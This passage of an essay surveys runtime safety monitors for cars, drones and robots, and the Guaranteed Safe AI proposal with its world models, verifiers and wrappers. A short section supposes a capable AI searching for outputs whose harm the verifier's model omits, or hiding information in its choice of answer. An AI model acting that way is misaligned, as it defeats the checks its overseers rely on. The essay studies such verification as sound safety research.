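Bansal and colleagues had more trouble with needless interventions. They combined a learned driving system with a verified layer that brakes when the laser scanner finds an obstacle the learned system has missed. The scanner is certain to detect any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance, and this determines the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. The table shows ten simulated runs per cell, in which they made the learned system miss a parked obstacle.

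| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: crashes | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 10 |
| With braking layer | 0 | 1 |
| With braking layer that knows the lanes | 0 | 7 |

The layer in the last row gets its lane information from the learned system, which safety engineers normally forbid. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds as long as the missed obstacle is the learned system's only mistake. If the system also gets the lanes wrong, the layer might ignore an obstacle straight ahead that it would have braked for with the correct lanes. They reply, correctly, that a car with the wrong lanes is unsafe anyway, but the more cautious layer would have prevented a collision with that obstacle. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles.

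Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, studied a different kind of fault. They gave a simulated car bad route commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs. A monitor that also predicted the rest of the mission had a detection rate of 59% and raised the share of successful missions from 44% to 73%. In runs without faults, it wrongly rejected between 1% and 11% of commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted. The fallback, which slows the car and keeps it in its lane, had taken over in all 30 missions that still failed, so better detection alone would not have saved most of them.

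### What a monitor cannot observe

Sensors can measure speed and position, but not a Lipschitz constant. If the brakes respond late between 12.2 and 12.3 m/s, a monitor that compares each stop with the proven range will discover the fault only when the car brakes from one of those speeds. The car cannot avoid these speeds, because it passes through them every time it accelerates from 12 to 13 m/s. A fallback that uses the same brake software has the same fault. According to *GURU*, the main shared-fault concern in nuclear plants is software faults in identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs. A second brake system with separately written software would help against the late response, but not against ice.

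Someone must also state an assumption before a monitor can check it, but Li and colleagues found that papers on cyber-physical systems rarely state their assumptions about neural networks explicitly.

A monitor can miss failures even when its rule is precise. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) monitored a network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. Their rule required any pedestrian within 30 m to have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary scenarios the monitor raised no false alarms, which puts the true false-alarm rate at no more than 3.6% with 95% confidence. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare or obstructed views, the network failed 31 times and the monitor flagged 29 of those failures. It missed the two in which the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue.

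Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has the correct label. On a road there is no correct label to compare with, which *Science of Safe AI* describes as a general limitation of run-time monitoring. A simpler check can sometimes replace the missing label. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes an automated vehicle with a second detection system that uses geometry instead of AI. This system may not distinguish a pedestrian from a statue, but the car should brake for both.

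A monitor that learns from data needs its own guarantee, but Garov and Chaudhuri's theorem means that a detector of unfamiliar inputs can have one only under further assumptions. In Dario and colleagues' tests on distorted pictures, a monitor of picture properties without such a guarantee performed badly. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of the pictures, and the monitor missed 85% of those mistakes. With mild noise, the monitor rejected nearly every picture, although the network had handled more than two thirds of them correctly.

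Some monitors keep learning after release. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests one on robots after unannounced changes. In pairs of one failing and one successful run, it rated the failing run as riskier 85% of the time, compared with 75.5% for a monitor that had stopped learning. But the two performed equally well right after each change, and the learning monitor did better only as it received the outcomes of new runs. It therefore offers no advantage in predicting the first failure after a change, even though that failure may injure someone.

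### When a guarantee with many exceptions is worth having

Stopping is a good fallback for a linen cart in a corridor, but it can be dangerous for a car on a freeway. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback might be to climb away and try again. That takes fuel and enough height, so the recoverable set has to account for both. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a component's uncertainty score has meaning only through what the rest of the system does with it. An alarm likewise has meaning only through the system's response to it.

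False alarms also add up quickly. A monitor that checks 20 times a second and gives a false alarm once in a million checks will interrupt a car about every 14 hours of driving. Actual monitors can give false alarms far more often. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) reports the following results for a monitor that detects damaged drone blades from their vibrations.

| Damage detected | False alarm rate | Real alarms, if 1 check in 100 involves damage |
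|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.4% | 1 in 26 |
| 90% | 46.0% | 1 in 52 |
| 95% | 69.4% | 1 in 73 |

The paper calls the first row acceptable because a missed fault is worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable for an inspection before take-off, when an alarm takes a few minutes of a technician's time. It is much less convincing if every alarm forces the drone to land wherever it is.

Defenders of runtime assurance similarly accept that a guarantee may not cover rare conditions. Dario and colleagues' monitor rejects most foggy or noisy pictures, which they accept because such pictures are uncommon in practice. A guarantee that applies on 90 days out of 100 is still useful on those 90, provided that the system can recognise the other ten in time and do something safe instead.

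Many tasks meet both conditions. A delivery robot can wait on the pavement, a factory arm can pause, and a landing aid can switch itself off if the pilot is ready to land by eye. Waymo could suspend freeway rides and still carry passengers on city streets. But the reply fails for tasks that people need most in bad conditions. A rescue drone proven safe only in calm, clear weather will stay on the ground when someone goes missing in a storm.

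## Guarantees for general AI systems from a model of the world

Runtime assurance suits a machine with one job, such as landing an aircraft or following a path. A general AI system may write software in the morning and plan a drug trial in the afternoon, and nobody can declare one operating domain that covers both. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to get guarantees for such systems from three components:

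- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a program that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it fails to.

The verifier needs a world model because harm depends on the effects of an action. Without one, it can prove that an infusion pump never delivers more than 5 mg an hour, but whether 5 mg is safe depends on the drug and the patient. The AI system itself can remain a black box, because the verifier can check an output such as a treatment plan without analysing the network that produced it. This avoids the limits on verifying large networks.

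In the formal definition, $\pi$ is the rule by which the system chooses its actions, $m$ is the world model, and the specification $\psi$ assigns each pair $(\pi, m)$ a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier calculates $\psi(\pi, m)$ or an interval that contains it, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range, for example above 0.999999. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to help decide the range. Li and colleagues would call a pass an abstract guarantee, because it concerns the model $m$.

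The proposal grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none, only assumptions hidden in the training data | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a trained black-box simulator | the intuitions of human judges | improvised tests |
| 2 | machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | a standard set of tests |
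| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | hand-written, for a few simple properties | tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts | an automated search for failures |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | written by AI in parts that people audit | the same search, guided by the system's internal states |
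| 6 | | hand-written, for comprehensive properties | a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts | levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | the same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | a proven limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier strong enough at level 8 or above. A high level in one column does not make up for a low level in another. For example, the runway proof by Katz and colleagues used a sound verifier (level 9), but its camera images came from a trained image generator (level 1).

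### How the model represents ignorance

A world model can express Bayesian uncertainty, which gives each possibility a probability, or Knightian uncertainty, which lists the possibilities without assigning them probabilities. The formal definition allows both, because $m$ maps each state and action to a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The verifier has to cover every distribution in the set. If each distribution makes one outcome certain, the set amounts to a list of possible outcomes, like the worst-case sets used for deterministic bounds.

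Suppose the hospital linen cart's brakes fail on one trip in 1,000, and it drives slowly enough to stop for anyone as long as they work. The model doesn't restrict how people behave, so the verifier has to assume that somebody steps in front of the cart whenever the brakes fail. The proven limit is then one collision per 1,000 trips. With the added assumption that people step out on one trip in 50, independently of the brakes, the limit would be one collision per 50,000 trips. But that limit could be wrong on a day when a school class visits the hospital, because people might step out more often.

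The model itself may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the chance of this is at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved for $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least

$$(1 - \epsilon)^n .$$

A controller that acts 20 times a second takes 72,000 steps in an hour. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million per step, the guarantee for the hour is 93%, but if $\epsilon$ is one in 10,000, it falls to 0.07%, which is too low to be useful. The verifier cannot supply $\epsilon$ because it only works within the model.

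### A limit on harm for each action

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the proposal, has also worked on a version that doesn't rely on a single agreed world model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), he and his colleagues consider many theories of the world at once. Before each action, their method uses theories that are both plausible and pessimistic to calculate an upper bound on the probability that the action causes harm. If the bound is too high, a guardrail blocks the action.

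In a simplified example, a car is approaching a stopped lorry, and its software proposes keeping the same speed. The software uses three theories about the road.

| Theory | Probability at the start | Probability after sensor readings | Chance of a collision if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 99.45% | 0.01% |
| Wet | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Ice | 1% | 0.05% | 100% |

Averaging over the theories gives a collision risk of about 0.08%, which may look acceptable. The cautious rule instead keeps every theory whose probability is at least a hundredth of its starting value, and takes the worst prediction among them. The ice theory started at 1% and is now at 0.05%, above its cut-off of 0.01%, so the upper bound on the risk is 100% and the car has to slow down. If further readings eliminate both the ice and wet theories, the bound falls to 0.01%.

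The rule rarely discards the true theory. Bayes' rule says that for a theory $\tau$ and data $D$,

$$\frac{P(\tau)}{P(\tau \mid D)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(D \mid \tau)} .$$

If $\tau$ is true, the right-hand side averages at most 1 over the data that could arise. A positive quantity with an average of at most 1 can exceed 100 at most 1% of the time. The rule discards $\tau$ only when the right-hand side exceeds 100, so it discards a true $\tau$ at most 1% of the time. A standard extension of this argument covers the whole run instead of a single moment. The readings do not have to be independent, which is an advantage over most statistical guarantees for new data.

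The limit on harm therefore holds with 99% probability if the true theory is on the list. If the danger is a brake fault that none of the three theories includes, the calculation gives no protection. The theories also have to define harm correctly, and somebody has to compute the probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the exact calculation is usually intractable, and suggest neural networks that approximate it better the longer they train. I think this is a weak point for anyone who needs a guarantee today, because an approximation can be good on average and still miss an improbable theory that predicts disaster, and the rule depends on finding those theories.

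### Missing rules and unknown starting points

Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, while biology and society have no complete set of rules to write down. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, quotes his example of the Perseverance landing on Mars. Engineers had proved that the lander's software would run as designed, but the proof did not cover the descent or the possibility of a transistor failing inside the computer.

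Defenders of this approach accept that no model matches the world exactly, but argue that a model can be true without being exact. The proof requires a sound overapproximation, meaning a model whose set of possible outcomes always includes the real one. For example, "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature.

The same reply answers Dickson's second objection, that nobody can measure the starting state of the world in enough detail. Suppose a tank starts somewhere between 15 and 25 degrees, and its heater can add at most 2 degrees an hour. After ten hours the tank is at 45 degrees at most, wherever it started in that range. This works because the errors do not multiply. In a chaotic system, however, a sound range soon grows to include almost every possible state. The defence recommends the approach only for domains that chaotic dynamics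 do not dominate.

A model that works well in practice may not be sound. The defence cites a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot trained in a simulation that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, but the simulation has no certified error bound.

The dispute is strongest over machines that make DNA to order. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take a simulation of the whole human body. The defence proposes a narrower test, which would compare every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells and reject the sequence if any pair could let the virus into a cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is an acceptable drawback of a sound test.

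The narrower test improves on simulating a body, but it still needs a complete list of the surface proteins and a reliable model of how proteins interact. It covers only infection, so a sequence that encodes a poison could pass. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The defence concedes that its scheme is beyond current capabilities.

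Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour with Knightian uncertainty, by assuming that people may do anything within a stated set and proving safety for every case. This is workable for the linen cart, because a person in a corridor can only move so fast. It fails for a chatbot because, if a reader may do anything with an answer, almost any answer could lead to harm, and the verifier would have to reject nearly all of them.

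### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds also objects more generally that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list specific threats and ask why each would or would not be a problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing, since tests rely on assumptions too, but it does not show that the assumptions are true. Deriving a safety claim from assumptions is worthwhile when they are easier to check than the claim itself, as "the heater adds at most 2 degrees an hour" is easier to check than "the tank never overheats". The assumption "this model covers every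 way in which advice can hurt someone" is no easier to check than the claim that the advice is harmless.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a system can do harm by knowing one way to cause it, but a guarantee needs a model that covers every way. The system's knowledge may also be stored in a network that nobody can interpret, and they themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable.

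Unlike the weather, a capable AI system could search for outputs whose harm the model leaves out. The defence includes a suggestion to require a proof that the proposed solution is the only one that meets the specification. The system can then only give that solution or decline, which leaves it one bit of influence. A choice among 1,024 acceptable solutions could carry ten bits. Restricting the choice makes it harder for the system to hide something in its answer, but a unique solution can still cause harm that the model omits.

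### Rice's theorem

Another objection comes from Rice's theorem in the theory of computation. The theorem covers any property of what a program does, rather than how it is written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

To see why, suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever opens a dam's floodgates. For any program $P$ that has no access to the gates, we could build a new program that runs $P$ to the end and then opens them. The new program opens the gates if and only if $P$ finishes, so the checker could determine whether $P$ ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

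*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to general AI and extends it to systems that rewrite themselves. No procedure can determine, for every such system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite.

But engineers do not need a checker for every program. They can build a system so that a proof exists, and refuse to run anything that comes without one. For the dam, they could wrap the AI program in three instructions:

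1. Run the AI program for at most ten seconds.
2. If it has returned a command from the permitted list, carry out that command.
3. Otherwise, keep the gates shut.

If "open the gates" is not on the list, the whole system never opens them, whatever the AI program does and however often it rewrites itself, as long as the program cannot alter the wrapper or reach the gates another way. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research on programs that are correct by construction, where software derives both the program and the proof that it is correct from the specification.

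Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed, finite system can be certified, though the calculation may take impractically long. Gumbau Mezquita also regards containment as a sacrifice of generality, speed or exactness. That is fair, but the theorem does not establish how large the sacrifice has to be. A dam controller loses little by being limited to a short list of commands, but a household assistant needs a long list, and deciding which commands belong on it requires a model of the household.

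### Proofs in days

Until recently, a more practical objection was that proofs took too much work. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) gives the standard example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly one line per person per day.

AI has changed this. In September 2026 the AI system Claude completed the first computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. Claude finished before a human effort that had been under way since 2024. The proof also completed a list of 100 theorems that had served as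 a benchmark for 20 years, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026).

AI models are also starting to write software and prove that it meets its specification. Ammann describes a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which off-the-shelf models wrote code and a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. A team also used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

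A small program checks these proofs, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them or read 13 million lines. People need to examine only the statement and its definitions, which is manageable for Fermat's theorem. But even a simple statement can omit an important requirement. For example, a program that leaves every file unchanged would also satisfy the zlib property, without compressing anything.

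For a machine in the world, the statement to be proved includes a model of that world, and proving it faster does not show that the model is accurate. An AI system can prove in seconds the braking car's limit of 13.4 m, but the proof assumes that the road is dry, which the system cannot prove. A proof checker rejects a bad step at once, so the system can try again millions of times, whereas a wrong assumption about the road may go unnoticed until the road is wet.

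AI can still help with the modelling. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* predicts that AI assistants will suggest parts of a model and look for cases the modellers overlooked, while people audit the result. Such an assistant may well think of wet roads before an engineer does, but someone still has to measure how far the car rolls on them.

### The British programme

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to build "gatekeepers", which would check an AI system's outputs in safety-critical industries, and to win agreement that powerful AI should be used only through them.

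The programme has changed course twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a strand that would have trained specialised AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were likely to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million went to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

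Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, writes in its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. As proofs become easier to produce, she expects trust to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and part of the money goes to tools that help people audit them. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

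ARIA says it made the move because AI-assisted hacking is urgent, and does not say that modelling the physical world proved too hard. But the programme has moved to the area where a world model is easiest to get.

### Where a usable world model exists

Much of the world model for software already exists, because people design software and write down the rules by which it runs. The table compares software with other tasks that supporters and critics discuss.

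| Task | What the world model has to cover | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program into another language | the rules of both languages and the permitted inputs | good, because people wrote the rules |
| Protecting a network connection | the software, the hardware and what an attacker can do | good for the software, less certain for the rest |
| Balancing an electricity grid | power flows, equipment faults and the range of demand | reasonable, with known physics and many measurements |
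| Managing drug supplies | stocks, delivery times and how firms respond to shortages | reasonable for routine operation |
| Screening DNA orders | how unfamiliar proteins act on human cells | poor until biology advances |
| Giving advice in a chat | what each reader believes and does next | none in sight |

There is good evidence that guarantees for software can hold outside the model. Ammann describes a US defence programme whose verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter, withstood attacks by experts. But Dalrymple and colleagues mention verified systems that attackers have hacked by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had left out.

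Much of the work in the middle rows takes place away from the computer. To model pharmaceutical supply chains, one team in the British programme interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, gathering information that an AI prover can use but could not have deduced.

Even the defence of the proposal describes chatbots as a poor fit, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. The aim is to achieve breadth through many narrow guarantees, one for each grid, supply chain or piece of software. Each would cover an AI system only while it works through the gatekeeper for that task. ARIA had hoped that the most dangerous models might not become openly available, but says that events have since refuted this. A model that has to pass a verifier before it can act on the power grid may therefore also be answering questions in an ordinary chat window without one.
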